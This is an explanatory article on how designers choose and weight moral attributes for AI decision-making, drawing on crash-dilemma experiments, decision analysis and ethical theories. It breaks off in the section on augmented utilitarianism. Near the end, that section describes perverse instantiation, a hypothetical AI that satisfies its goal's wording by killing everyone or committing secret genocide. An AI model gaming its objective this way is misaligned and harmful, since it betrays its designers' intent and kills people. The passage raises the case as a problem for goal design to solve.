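# How to find the attributes that matter in moral decisions by AI systems

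## What a moral attribute is and what a good list must do

Machine ethics is the study of how to build ethical decision-making into computers, robots and other automated machines. In one branch, designers list the considerations that should count, such as physical harm, legality or responsibility for the danger, and the software compares the available actions on each of them. Each item on the list is a moral attribute, which is a feature of a situation, an action or an agent that counts as a reason in a moral judgement. Philosophers, psychologists, engineers and decision analysts have proposed ways to draw up the list. Most of the worked examples come from automated driving and the allocation of donated kidneys.

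A system can also do without a list. A driving system, for example, may learn from camera footage and recorded driving without representing harm or fairness separately. In *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (2024), Gros and three co-authors object that people cannot properly inspect or correct the values in such a system, or explain an accident in court, and they want the goals written out. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues worry that software copying past human decisions has little to copy when a new disease fills the intensive-care wards and nobody has faced quite the same choice before. Both objections favour an explicit list.

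### Why age is not yet a reason

An empty automated vehicle's brakes fail as it approaches a crossing, and it can only steer towards a child or towards an adult. Experimenters have repeatedly found that most people would spare the child. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, point out that this finding doesn't show why. People may think children are less able to get out of the way. They may hold a "fair innings" view, on which everyone should have the chance to live a certain number of years, and the child has had few of them. Or perhaps they are thinking of how the death would affect a family.

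Which of these reasons lies behind the choice makes no difference at this crossing, but it does with different pedestrians. A frail woman of eighty is as slow as the child, so anyone moved by vulnerability will want to protect her too, while anyone moved by unlived years will not. A fit sixteen-year-old has many unlived years but is not especially vulnerable, so the two groups swap positions. If grief is what matters, a father of four may have a stronger claim than either. A rule that favours the younger person matches the public's verdict in the first case but may depart from it in the next, and nobody could tell why from the rule.

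Age is an instance, the field's term for an observable fact that stands in for one or more moral attributes. Gros and colleagues sort their material into five tiers, with attributes on the fourth and instances on the fifth. They list age under three attributes (perceived vulnerability, social status and fair innings) and note that it can also be relevant to psychological harm. They report results only for attributes, because an instance that points to several attributes cannot explain a decision. Software still needs instances, because a camera can detect that someone looks about eight years old but not that they are entitled to more years of life.

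An attribute level is a value that an attribute can take, such as minor injury or death for physical harm. These levels are unrelated to the five tiers. A weight is a number that represents how much an attribute counts relative to the others.

### Putting the attributes into a formula

Once designers have their attributes, they need a way to combine them. A goal function is any mathematical criterion that scores how desirable an outcome is, and an ethical goal function does this by moral attributes. The idea comes from augmented utilitarianism, a descriptive framework that takes its values from society. Gros and colleagues give the simplest version as a weighted sum:

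U(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Here x is a state of the world that an action would bring about. Aᵢ(x) is the level of attribute i in that state, for example "serious injury". The function uᵢ turns the level into a score, wᵢ is the attribute's weight, and Σ means adding up the weighted scores for all the attributes. The vehicle takes the action with the highest total. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual rule is to multiply the total for each outcome by its probability, add the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest sum. In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) takes this rule from the axioms of utility theory.

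Suppose the child has run out against a red light and the adult is crossing on green. The numbers in the table are invented. Scores run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so less harm means a higher score.

| Attribute | Weight | Score if the vehicle steers towards the adult | Score if it steers towards the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Years not yet lived | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
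| Responsibility for the danger | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Weighted total | | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Steering towards the child scores lower on harm because the same impact does more damage to a smaller body. It scores higher on responsibility because the adult did nothing to create the danger, but that score is 0.6 and not 1 because few people would hold a child fully responsible. The totals are 0.10 + 0.21 + 0.02 = 0.33 for steering towards the adult and 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.20 for steering towards the child, so the vehicle spares the child.

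If we leave out the years not yet lived, the totals fall to 0.12 and 0.17, and the vehicle steers at the child. Rescaling the two remaining weights to add up to 1 doesn't change the choice, because it multiplies both totals by the same factor.

Leaving an attribute out amounts to giving it a weight of zero. In this case, a bad estimate of the weight would have done less damage. With a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the vehicle would still have spared the child, by 0.19 to 0.18. The omission matters because the attributes conflict. If the child had also been crossing on green, the vehicle would have spared the child with or without the missing row.

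A weighted sum also assumes preferential independence, which is Keeney's main condition. It means that the rate at which someone would trade one attribute for another does not depend on the levels of the rest. Moral attributes can easily violate this condition. Many people would let a vehicle cross a solid line on an empty road to save five minutes, but not if a cyclist were in the other lane, so the trade between legality and arrival time depends on the risk of harm. A second condition is that preferences between gambles on one attribute must not depend on the levels of the others. By Keeney's theorem, if these conditions hold for three or more attributes, the attributes can be combined only by a weighted sum or by a multiplicative form with one extra constant. Keeney thought these simple forms might be good approximations even where the conditions do not hold exactly, but whether this is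 true for life-and-death choices needs to be tested.

### Finding, weighting and deciding what ought to count

Building a goal function involves finding candidate attributes, estimating their weights, and deciding which of them ought to count. Researchers often do all three in one step. In the online Moral Machine experiment, for example, people chose between two crash outcomes, and their choices yielded weights for the features the designers had varied. Participants could not add features that the designers had left out. A large weight on a feature also does not by itself show that a vehicle should use it.

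Awad and colleagues describe a procedure for kidney allocation that separates finding the relevant attributes from weighting them. Researchers first ask the public which features of a patient are morally relevant, such as urgency, and which are not, such as race. They then show people pairs of patients with different profiles, ask who should get the kidney, and use a large number of answers to estimate how much each relevant feature counts. They can later adjust the trained system using evidence about what unbiased participants would choose. The procedure excludes race before anyone estimates a weight for it, but only because the public considers it irrelevant. Gros and colleagues write that the legislator should decide whether to keep an attribute, and that they have no legitimacy to decide this themselves.

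A German commission on automated vehicles, which began in 2016, made a decision of this kind. It prohibited using victims' ages to choose whom to save, although research on public opinion showed that people would typically spare the young over the old. In the invented example, this ban would nearly delete the middle row, because software could hardly estimate unlived years without estimating age. The vehicle would then steer at the child. Banning an instance such as age also has a wider effect than banning an attribute, because it removes evidence for everything the instance stands for. Here that includes vulnerability, unless the software can estimate it some other way, perhaps from a pedestrian's size or gait.

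The commission and the public were answering different questions. Descriptive ethics studies the moral beliefs and judgements people actually have, while normative ethics tries to determine what is right and wrong. An attribute is descriptively relevant if it affects people's judgements, and normatively relevant if it ought to affect them.

People can respond to an attribute without knowing it. Awad and colleagues consider running a learning algorithm over a hospital's past decisions about scarce intensive care. The algorithm might reveal variables that appear in no official protocol and that clinicians do not realise they use. Some could be sound criteria and others prejudice. No one could tell which were which from the records alone, and Awad and colleagues would leave that judgement to ethicists and clinicians, with input from the public.

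People may endorse different attributes after reflection. Most people don't know how much pain and inconvenience kidney dialysis involves, or how long a patient can live on it, and learning these facts might change their view of who should come first. Reflection can also turn people against an attribute. For example, they may stop supporting priority for patients in good general health once they realize that poorer patients tend to have more illnesses because they are poor, so the priority partly favors wealthier patients. For this reason, Awad and colleagues take seriously the proposal to program machines with what the public would believe if they were free of ignorance, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion and bias.

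On one respectable view, people's considered judgements come close to justifying an attribute. In reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy that Awad and colleagues adapt for machines, one goes back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, revising one or the other until they agree. Considered judgements are then part of the justification, but they are also open to revision, as are the principles. A fully informed public may still want to spare the young while a commission holds that age should not decide who lives, and a larger survey will not end that disagreement. Evidence about what people respond to is valuable for finding candidate attributes and for exposing those that people disown once they notice them, but it does not show that an attribute ought to count.

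### What decision analysts ask of a set of attributes

Decision analysts, who study how to make complicated choices systematically, were working on the problem of lists decades before anyone had an automated vehicle to program. Raiffa (1969), in *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, described a hierarchical procedure for obtaining a relevant list, with examples from transport planning and medical treatment. Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, then treated the whole subject at book length. The word "attribute" is narrower in this literature. For Keeney it is a measurement scale that shows how far a decision maker has achieved an objective, so that reducing harm would be the objective and severity of injury the attribute. The requirements carry over all the same. Five of them go back to Keeney and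 Raiffa:

- Complete: the set covers everything that matters to the decision.
- Operational: someone can measure or predict each attribute for each option.
- Decomposable: people can assess the attributes in parts, without holding all of them in mind at once.
- Non-redundant: no concern enters twice.
- Small: the set has no more members than the decision needs.

Franco and Montibeller (2010), in *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions*, give a similar list. They also ask that everyone in the deciding group understand each objective, and they include preferential independence, which makes it possible to assess one objective without considering the others.

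Age is a poor attribute by these standards. A designer who lists vulnerability, unlived years and age counts the child's youth at least twice. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, say each attribute should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable, and age does not directly measure vulnerability or grief. But the better attributes are often less operational. According to Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, machine ethics has still not solved the problem of turning high-level values such as safety and fairness into something a system can use.

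Adding attributes can make a list more complete, but it also makes the list harder to use. Each attribute in a weighted sum needs its own scoring function and weight, and someone has to question people to obtain both. The work grows much faster if the attributes interact. Keeney recounts a study in which Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots about the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. Their formula allowed for interactions, so the three attributes required three scoring functions and eight constants. Each further attribute would roughly double the number of constants. Wind and nearby aircraft also affect safety, but Yntema and Klem held them at a standard level. This kept the list short, but it was then complete, at most, for landings in standard conditions.

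Nobody can hold the conditions on a public road at a standard level. A designer might instead drop any attribute that hardly ever changes the choice. That is sensible, but the designer has to examine cases where attributes conflict, and those may be rare. In the invented example, the unlived years made a difference only because the child had crossed on red.

The way a list is built also affects what ends up on it. Franco and Montibeller describe a top-down approach, which starts from an overall objective and divides it, and a bottom-up approach, which starts from the options and looks for what distinguishes them. Behavioural researchers have found that the two can produce hierarchies of different shapes, because people partly construct their values while answering questions. Someone who works bottom-up at the crossing will probably write down "age" first, since that is the visible difference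 between the pedestrians, and so will list an instance of an attribute instead of the attribute itself.

The harder problem is deciding whose objectives the list must cover. A decision analyst has a client. Franco and Montibeller call a list complete when it covers the essential objectives of an organisation, and the analyst and client decide together which stakeholders to involve. Keeney modelled a hospital blood bank with two attributes, the percentage of blood in short supply and the percentage that went out of date, and he could check his assumptions with the nurse who ordered the blood. A self-driving vehicle endangers strangers who are not the analyst's clients. Its list can be complete only relative to a particular public or theory, and choosing one is itself a moral decision.

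### What "grounded" can mean

Gros and colleagues complain that the attributes in earlier vehicle studies "seem to lack scientific grounding". An attribute can be grounded in three senses. It may follow from a stated theory, as fair innings follows from a principle in biomedical ethics. Experiments may support it, if people's judgements change when researchers vary only that attribute. Or the public may endorse it when asked. Poszler, who writes of a mix of "ethically grounded and socially shared principles", seems to use "grounded" only for support from ethical theory and to treat public agreement as separate.

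An attribute can have one kind of grounding and lack another. Gros and colleagues took social utility, the idea that some people's survival benefits society more than others', from biomedical ethics, but they concede that it is controversial and not widely accepted. The preference for sparing the young has ample experimental support, but it is unclear from the experiments which attribute explains it. If a hundred respondents rate fair innings as relevant, that shows some public support for the theory but doesn't make it any stronger or weaker, and a philosopher's good argument for fair innings is not evidence that people will accept a vehicle that acts on it.

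## Where the attributes in crash-dilemma experiments came from

Gros and colleagues' complaint about grounding concerns five experiments on crash dilemmas that appeared between 2017 and 2021. In these experiments a collision is unavoidable, and participants make a forced choice between the outcomes on offer. Gros and colleagues object that the experimenters do not explain how they chose their attributes, do not let participants add their own, and do not try to list every attribute relevant to the decision. They also object that the experimenters vary instances such as age, so nobody learns why participants chose as they did. Finally, the experimenters combine attributes at random, which Gros and colleagues think makes it hard to tell what each one contributed.

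Gros and colleagues explain this complaint for only one of the five experiments, the Moral Machine. They also name experiments by Sütfeld, Faulhaber, Kallioinen and de Melo, each with colleagues, but the complaint may not apply to those. Faulhaber's group, for example, did explain its choices.

### Forty million choices about failed brakes

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues put a game online in June 2016 and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories (*The Moral Machine experiment*, 2018). In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and it can either stay on course or swerve. Two drawings show who dies in each case, and the player clicks on the outcome they prefer. One to five characters die in each drawing, out of a cast of twenty that includes a baby in a stroller, a female athlete, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat.

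The researchers built the dilemmas from nine factors. Six describe the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car stays or swerves, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each session had thirteen dilemmas, two for each of the six character factors and one fully random dilemma. For an age dilemma, Awad and colleagues explain in their supplement, the software might put two girls on one side and two elderly women on the other, so the groups differed in age but not in gender or number. It then set the other three factors at random.

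Players most strongly favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare women over men, athletes over large people, executives over homeless people and lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers, and they had slight preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course. Almost half a million players filled in a survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues split them by age, gender, income, education, politics and religion, and every subgroup favoured the same side on all nine factors. But the players were self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want.

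### What one can learn from random combinations

To extract these preferences, Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis. In this technique people choose between options that differ in several features at once, and a statistician works out from a large number of choices how much each feature contributed. Their measure is the average marginal component effect. For age, in simplified form, it is

Δ(age) = Σₜ p(t) [P(spared | younger, t) − P(spared | older, t)]

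Here t is one combination of all the other features in the dilemma, such as a red light and a swerve, and p(t) is the share of dilemmas with that combination. Each P is the probability that players spare the group in question. The formula averages the difference that age makes under each combination.

This average is trustworthy because the attributes were combined at random. If the children had usually had a green light and the elderly a red one, respect for the law would have looked like a preference for youth. Random assignment gives children a red light as often as anyone else, so the influence of the lights cancels out. Gros and colleagues' objection to random combination therefore fails as a point about measurement.

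Every age dilemma was a choice between a younger group and an older one, so the age effect of 0.49 means that players spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. The effect of staying on course was 0.06, which means that players stayed on course about 53% of the time and swerved about 47%.

Part of the objection still holds, because very different individual choices can produce the same average. An effect of about 0.49 would appear if half of the players always saved the younger group and the other half ignored age. It would also appear if everyone favoured the young but chose the older group in one case out of four because of a red light or a swerve. Awad and colleagues calculated some effects separately, for example for passengers and for pedestrians, which helps check for the second possibility, but the headline figures still don't show how any one person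 weighs age against legality.

The size of an effect also depends on which groups the researchers pair. Suppose half of the age dilemmas had offered two groups of the same age. Players could not have favoured youth in those, so each group would have survived half the time on average. The overall survival rate would have dropped from 75% to about 62% for the younger groups and risen from 25% to about 38% for the older ones. The effect would have fallen to about 0.25, without any change in anyone's moral views. Awad and colleagues point this out, and expect that such dilemmas would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, leave the effect of number unchanged, and increase the effects of legality, of being a pedestrian and of staying on course. A designer who used the published effects as weights in a goal function would therefore also be copying a decision about how to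 pair the groups.

### Choosing a lane in virtual reality

Researchers at Osnabrück University wanted to observe people driving instead of asking them to judge drawings. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues put 105 people in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Two obstacles emerged from the fog, one in each lane, and the driver had either one second or four seconds to choose between them. The seventeen possible obstacles included inanimate objects, animals, single people and groups. Some trials left one lane empty to check for mistakes. Drivers hit the only obstacle in 12.0% of those trials when they had one second to decide, against 2.8% when they had four, so some of the hurried choices were evidently mistakes.

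Sütfeld and colleagues then compared three models for predicting the choices. The first had a separate parameter for every possible pair of obstacles. The second gave each obstacle a number, its "value of life", and predicted that drivers would tend to spare the obstacle with the higher number. The third gave one number to each of five categories: nothing, objects, animals, humans, and groups. When drivers had four seconds to decide, the models predicted 89.3%, 91.6% and 91.2% of their choices, respectively. The five-category model scored best on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters.

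Sütfeld and colleagues expected distinctions among humans, such as age, to be important, but had to reject this hypothesis. Their drivers seldom had to choose between two people, which may explain the apparent contradiction with the Moral Machine. Only five of more than 900 four-second trials required a choice between a man and a woman. Drivers who mostly choose between people, animals and objects will mostly save people, so there is little data in which age could make a difference. The model did give a boy a higher value than a man, 2.76 against 2.12, which implies that drivers would spare the boy in about 65% of direct comparisons. The options that experimenters offer can therefore determine which attributes seem to matter.

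Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, used a similar virtual car and analysed the choices of 189 people. Drivers almost always hit the smaller group. Only 7 of the 189 steered at the larger group when the choice was between one person and two, 7 when it was between one and six, and 12 when it was between one and four. Drivers also tended to spare children over adults and adults over the elderly. Most were willing to drive onto a sidewalk and hit one person there to avoid several people in the road, although in the best-fitting model they did this consistently only when there were at least three people in the road. In further trials, the driver could save a group by steering off a cliff, and the switch to doing so came when the group had five people.

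*Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues, 2018) seems to discuss the same experiment from a philosophical angle. Its 189 participants (62 women and 127 men, mean age 24.32) match Faulhaber's exactly, and Faulhaber and colleagues mention a companion study by Bergmann, Schlicht and Meixner. The agreement between the two papers about self-sacrifice, age and sidewalks should therefore not count as a replication.

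### Which experimenters explained their choices

| Study | What the researchers varied | Reason they give |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Species, number, age, gender, fitness, social status, legality of crossing, passenger or pedestrian, staying or swerving | They cite earlier surveys on number and age and link staying or swerving to a known bias towards inaction. They do not say why these nine belong together. |
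| Sütfeld and colleagues | Seventeen obstacles and an empty lane | A single scale of value might cover any pair of obstacles a car could meet. Their introduction and methods do not say why they used these seventeen. |
| Faulhaber and colleagues | Number, age, kneeling or standing, road or sidewalk, self-sacrifice | Earlier experiments for number and age, German law for the sidewalk, surveys for self-sacrifice, and a control for height in the case of kneeling |
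| Bergmann and colleagues | Apparently the same experiment | The options correspond to opposing positions that people take on traffic dilemmas. |

The criticism that attributes go unexplained applies well to the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues come closest to justifying their choices when they describe what a typical survey tests and refer to earlier work on number and age. They explain that a typical survey covers only a few factors because each added factor requires a much larger sample. That accounts for how they could test nine factors, but not for why they chose fitness and social status. In the supplement they say what each factor tests, for example whether users will save a fitter person over a less fit one, but not why they included it.

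The need to show each factor in a small drawing may have influenced which factors were chosen. Such a drawing can show a cane or a briefcase but not a grieving family. Awad and colleagues do not give this as their reason, but it would explain why so many of the nine factors are instances rather than moral attributes.

In the supplement, Awad and colleagues call the social status factor "social value" and divide it into three ranks, with homeless people and criminals at the bottom, ordinary men and women in the middle, and pregnant women, doctors and executives at the top. They say that the ranking follows common perceptions and that they do not endorse it. For the article they kept only the comparison between homeless people and executives, to get a cleaner measure of status. This was sensible, because an average over all these characters would have mixed several moral attributes together.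 A player might save the pregnant woman for the sake of the unborn child and the doctor for the sake of future patients, and might sacrifice the criminal because he seems to deserve it.

Faulhaber and colleagues did much better, stating five hypotheses and giving a reason for nearly every one. Their case for the sidewalk is the most developed. German law punishes driving on it, so drivers may have learned to avoid it. They also argue that someone who steps into the road implicitly accepts some risk of injury, while someone who stays on the sidewalk can expect to be safe. Despite this moral argument, the sidewalk had surprisingly little effect on what drivers did, so an attribute can evidently have a good argument behind it and still have little effect on decisions.

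Their reasons for including number and age are weaker, because they mostly cite earlier experiments that had found an effect. This gives the attributes experimental support but leaves open where the earlier experimenters got them.

Bergmann and colleagues want an automated vehicle's decisions to rest on factors that established ethical theories recognise. They begin with the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that actively causing a death is harder to justify than letting deaths happen. On a strict reading, a driver should stay in lane even if this kills more people. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, favours saving the larger number. Deontology, which judges actions by duties and rights, forbids using a person merely as a means. Even so, these theories account for only part of the list of attributes. The number of victims and the difference between staying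 and swerving follow from them, but age, at least in the paper's discussion, is one of several further issues that the experiment covers.

### What age stood for

Gros and colleagues are right that the Moral Machine does not establish why players spared children. But its design counts against one reason they suggest, that children seem less able to get out of the way in time. Everyone in the car's path is certain to die, so the chance of jumping clear should not matter to a player who accepts the scenario as drawn. Players also sacrificed elderly people, though many of them are slow too. The number of unlived years, a family's grief and the thought that children are innocent all remain possible reasons.

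Age may stand for different things in different cultures. Players from collectivist cultures had a weaker preference for sparing the young, which Awad and colleagues link to those cultures' respect for older people. If so, the published effect of age is the net result of at least two attributes with opposite effects.

In the virtual car, by contrast, drivers could reasonably have been thinking about who would survive. The screen went black just before the impact, and the car was going only 36 km/h. Some participants said afterwards that this was too slow to kill anyone. Faulhaber and colleagues admit that their drivers may have hit adults instead of children partly because adults are more likely to survive.

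To help separate the possible reasons for sparing children, Faulhaber and colleagues included some trials with a kneeling adult who was as tall as the child. Drivers spared the child over the kneeling adult, so height alone cannot explain the preference for children. They also spared the kneeling adult over the standing one, so something besides age influenced them too. The researchers argue that a kneeling adult is at increased risk of a fatal injury, and that drivers who cared only about this risk would have treated the child and the kneeling adult alike. They suggest that people may be estimating the years of healthy life that a collision would destroy, which health researchers measure in disability-adjusted life years.

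A randomised experiment could answer Gros and colleagues' question by including characters like the kneeling adult, who shares one property with the child but lacks the others. To test whether unlived years matter, a researcher could add a child with a terminal illness, or tell participants how long each person can expect to live. If the preference for the child then disappeared, unlived years would be the likely reason. The researcher would need a list of possible reasons beforehand, and that list has to come from theory or from asking people.

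### No room for a tenth factor

Players could not add attributes. The Moral Machine website had a Design mode, in which players could create their own scenarios and show injuries or unknown outcomes instead of deaths, but Awad and colleagues did not discuss data from this mode in their article. After a session, players could also correct a summary of their moral priorities, but only for the same nine factors.

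Whether the lack of a complete list of attributes is a fault depends on the experimenters' aims. Awad and colleagues never claimed to have one, and they write that even with their sample they could not capture all the complexity of these dilemmas. To keep the project manageable, they left out uncertainty about who the characters were and what would happen to them. They also left out family ties between the player and the victims, citing their own earlier research, which had found no strong effect.

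The number of possible dilemmas also made it hard to add more factors. The six character factors allow 1,421,927 different dilemmas. The car's course has two settings, and the characters' position and the traffic lights have three each, so the total is 18 times as large, or about 25.6 million. One more factor with two settings would have doubled it. A conjoint study needs enough answers to estimate each effect, and more to estimate how the factors interact, although it does not have to show every dilemma.

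Faulhaber and colleagues excluded an attribute that they had reason to think mattered. All their virtual pedestrians were male, because earlier work by Sütfeld's group had suggested that drivers treat men and women differently. Keeping gender from disturbing the other results is good experimental practice, but it means that a designer who takes a list of attributes from the study will miss a known candidate. Faulhaber and colleagues also say that their results may serve as a guideline for implementing moral decisions in vehicles. Awad and colleagues suggest that the preferences for humans, for larger numbers and for the young could be "essential building blocks for machine ethics", or at least essential topics for policymakers. Incompleteness does not undermine the experiments as measurements of particular effects, but it is a serious objection to building a vehicle's goal function from them.

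A fixed list also restricts what researchers can learn about disagreement. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries and grouped them into three broad clusters, Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Players from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. But all the players had judged the same nine factors, so the comparison could only show that countries weight these factors differently. The experiment could not have detected a consideration that people in some country would have listed but none of the researchers had thought of.

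### When people may treat everyone equally

Moral Machine players also could not answer that a factor should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020) ran a survey that offered this option. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, describe the survey and dispute what one can conclude from it. The survey had eight questions, one for each Moral Machine factor except species. The question about age offered three policies for self-driving cars: kill children and save elderly people, kill elderly people and save children, or treat the lives of both equally. About 80% of participants chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was also the most common answer to every other question except the one about saving many or few.

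Awad and colleagues object to the wording. The first two options contain the word "kill" and the third does not, although one could just as truthfully describe the third as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray used a less favourable wording in a second study, and support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Even if age was among those questions, a fall of 27 points from 80% would leave a narrow majority for equality.

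They also reply that players who wanted cars to ignore age could have tried to ignore it themselves, and that if most had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. This is correct, but it shows only that most players did not consistently ignore age, not that they wanted engineers to program a preference for the young. Someone can think that a car should not take age into account and still click on the drawing in which the child lives when the game requires an answer and the groups differ only in age. The click also doesn't record how strong the player's preference was.

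The most useful part of the reply is previously unpublished data from Awad and colleagues. After their thirteen dilemmas, 585,531 players had used sliders to say how much each of the nine factors should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Their answers clearly favoured saving humans, larger groups, younger people and those who crossed legally. For gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and staying or swerving, the most common answer was equal treatment. It was also the most common answer for social status, although players had favoured people of high status in the dilemmas.

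One weakness of these data is that each slider started at a rough estimate of the player's preference, calculated from their choices in the game. Players may have left it near that point for lack of a better idea. Awad and colleagues therefore also looked at just the players who had moved the slider in question, and found the same pattern. But for at least one slider, only about a third of players had moved it.

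The most frequent answers in the two surveys conflict less than the exchange suggests. In both, people most often chose equal treatment for gender, fitness, social status, passengers versus pedestrians, and staying versus swerving, and they most often preferred to save more people. The surveys differ on age and jaywalkers. The agreement matters more for drawing up a list of attributes. Gender, fitness and status had positive effects in the forced choices, but when people could say that these should not count, they most often did. A designer who relied on the forced choices alone would have put all three on the list.

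Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices about status may reflect an implicit bias that players would not want a vehicle to act on. They leave open whether the two methods measure one stable set of preferences or different parts of preferences that are inconsistent and unsettled. If the preferences are unsettled, neither method can count as correct, and a designer would need to know which answers people stand by when they see both sets.

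### Dilemmas as a source of attributes

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* discusses a more basic criticism, made by Himmelreich, that dilemmas present the wrong kind of choice. A dilemma calls for an individual choice, while a society that has to regulate vehicles faces a collective one. Himmelreich argues that because people disagree about moral principles, they need a compromise that most of them can accept. The paper agrees that a solution needs broad acceptance, but questions why one based on moral principles could not get it. In any case, the criticism is less damaging to a list of attributes than to a finished set of rules, because people who would give an attribute very different weights can still agree that it belongs on the list.

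The way researchers present a dilemma might also change the answers. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment on the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would stop a train and save five people. Around 10% of participants endorsed the push when they read about it, but in virtual reality participants pushed in up to 70% of trials. Presentation seems to matter less in crash dilemmas. *How does the method change what we measure?* reports two studies of traffic dilemmas in which participants made largely the same decisions in text as in virtual reality. This makes it easier to compare results from drawings, questionnaires and virtual cars, but it isn't evidence about attributes that all of them leave out.

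A bigger gap is that neither the Moral Machine nor the Osnabrück experiments varied the probability of harm. Awad and colleagues note that vehicles will more often have to divide up a risk of harm than choose a certain victim. Sütfeld and colleagues ask what a car should do if it can either kill a dog almost certainly or take a 5% risk of injuring a person. A goal function can settle such cases only if it specifies how much worse the injury is than the dog's death, and a finding that people prefer humans to pets doesn't show that.

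Gros and colleagues add that life-and-death situations are exceptions and do not reflect how people normally use a vehicle. Awad and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that nobody knows how often dilemmas occur, partly because drivers who die in crashes cannot report whether they faced one, and that a society needs a rule however rare dilemmas are. Sütfeld and colleagues point out that with over a billion cars in the world, critical situations will arise every day. These are good reasons to study crashes, but a list of attributes drawn only from them could miss some that matter on ordinary trips. For example, someone choosing which pedestrian to hit is unlikely to care about arriving late or damaging the car. Researchers have also begun to collect moral judgements about more realistic traffic, for instance in *Goodness behind a wheel*.

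## Deriving attributes from ethical theory

Moral philosophers have long debated what counts as a moral reason, so their theories are an obvious source of attributes. The three theories that come up most often in machine ethics each focus on a different part of a situation. Consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, focuses on the outcome, deontology on the act itself, and virtue ethics on the agent's character, such as whether the agent is honest or reckless.

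None of these is specific enough to program. A consequentialist still has to say what makes an outcome good, and the answers vary. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) proposes well-being as a reasonable goal for advanced AI and mentions two ways psychologists measure it. One has five elements: positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. The other combines frequent good feelings, infrequent bad ones and satisfaction with life. Only a designer who started from the first measure would list relationships as an attribute.

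Each theory also misses things that the others include. A designer who counts only deaths ignores whether the vehicle drove onto a sidewalk to prevent them, and one who counts only broken rules ignores whether someone was bruised or killed.

### Ross's seven duties

The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that no single principle could account for all our moral reasons. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he proposed a list of prima facie duties, which are considerations that count for or against an action but that stronger ones can outweigh. Someone who has promised to meet a friend and comes across an accident on the way still has a reason to keep the promise, but a stronger reason to stop and help. Ross listed seven:

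- Fidelity: keeping promises and not deceiving people.
- Reparation: making up for wrongs one has done.
- Gratitude: repaying what others have done for one.
- Justice: seeing that people are as happy as they deserve to be.
- Beneficence: making other people's lives better.
- Self-improvement: becoming wiser or more virtuous.
- Non-maleficence: not harming others.

Ross arrived at these by reflecting on the convictions of thoughtful, educated people, which he treated as the data of ethics, much as a scientist treats observations. He offered the list "without claiming completeness or finality for it". To the objection that it was unsystematic, he replied that it made no claim to be ultimate. He also gave no general ranking of the duties. A designer can therefore take seven candidates from Ross, but no weights and no procedure for finding an eighth. (Moral particularists go further and doubt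 that a feature must count in the same direction in every case.)

Some of the seven duties have little to do with driving, but reparation might be relevant. A vehicle that has just hit someone arguably owes them help in a way that a passing vehicle does not. None of the crash experiments varied whether the vehicle had already hit someone, and reparation is also missing from the list for vehicles that Gros and colleagues derived from medical ethics.

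### Four principles for medicine

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (first edition 1979), adopted Ross's idea that a moral consideration is binding unless a stronger one outweighs it. Their approach, principlism, has four principles. Respect for autonomy protects people's own decisions, beneficence promotes their well-being, non-maleficence forbids harming them, and justice requires a fair distribution of benefits and burdens. A utilitarian and a Kantian can accept all four for different reasons, which is much of principlism's appeal in hospitals, where people have to make decisions without first settling which theory is true.

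The principles are too broad to settle cases by themselves, so doctors and ethicists have to specify them. For example, "respect autonomy" becomes "get the patient's informed consent before operating". To derive attributes from principlism, one similarly makes a principle more specific until reaching something that can differ between two options. Each step requires judgement, so two careful people could end up with different lists of attributes.

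### The four places of augmented utilitarianism

Aliman and Kester developed augmented utilitarianism for a different problem, which they call perverse instantiation, where a machine satisfies the wording of its goal in a way that nobody wanted. An AI that has to make all people happy might kill everyone, because then no unhappy people remain. A better goal does not necessarily help, since an AI that has to make all people flourish might carry out a secret genocide until the few survivors, unaware of it, all flourish. The final state scores well because the formula measures only the well-being of those who live in it. It leaves out the horror that the people writing the formula feel when they imagine how the AI would get there.

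Aliman and Kester therefore want to score the whole transition from the starting state through the action to the outcome, as judged by an observer whom they call the experiencer. One can write the difference in simplified form as

classical utilitarianism: u(s′)

augmented utilitarianism: uₑ(g, s, a, s′)

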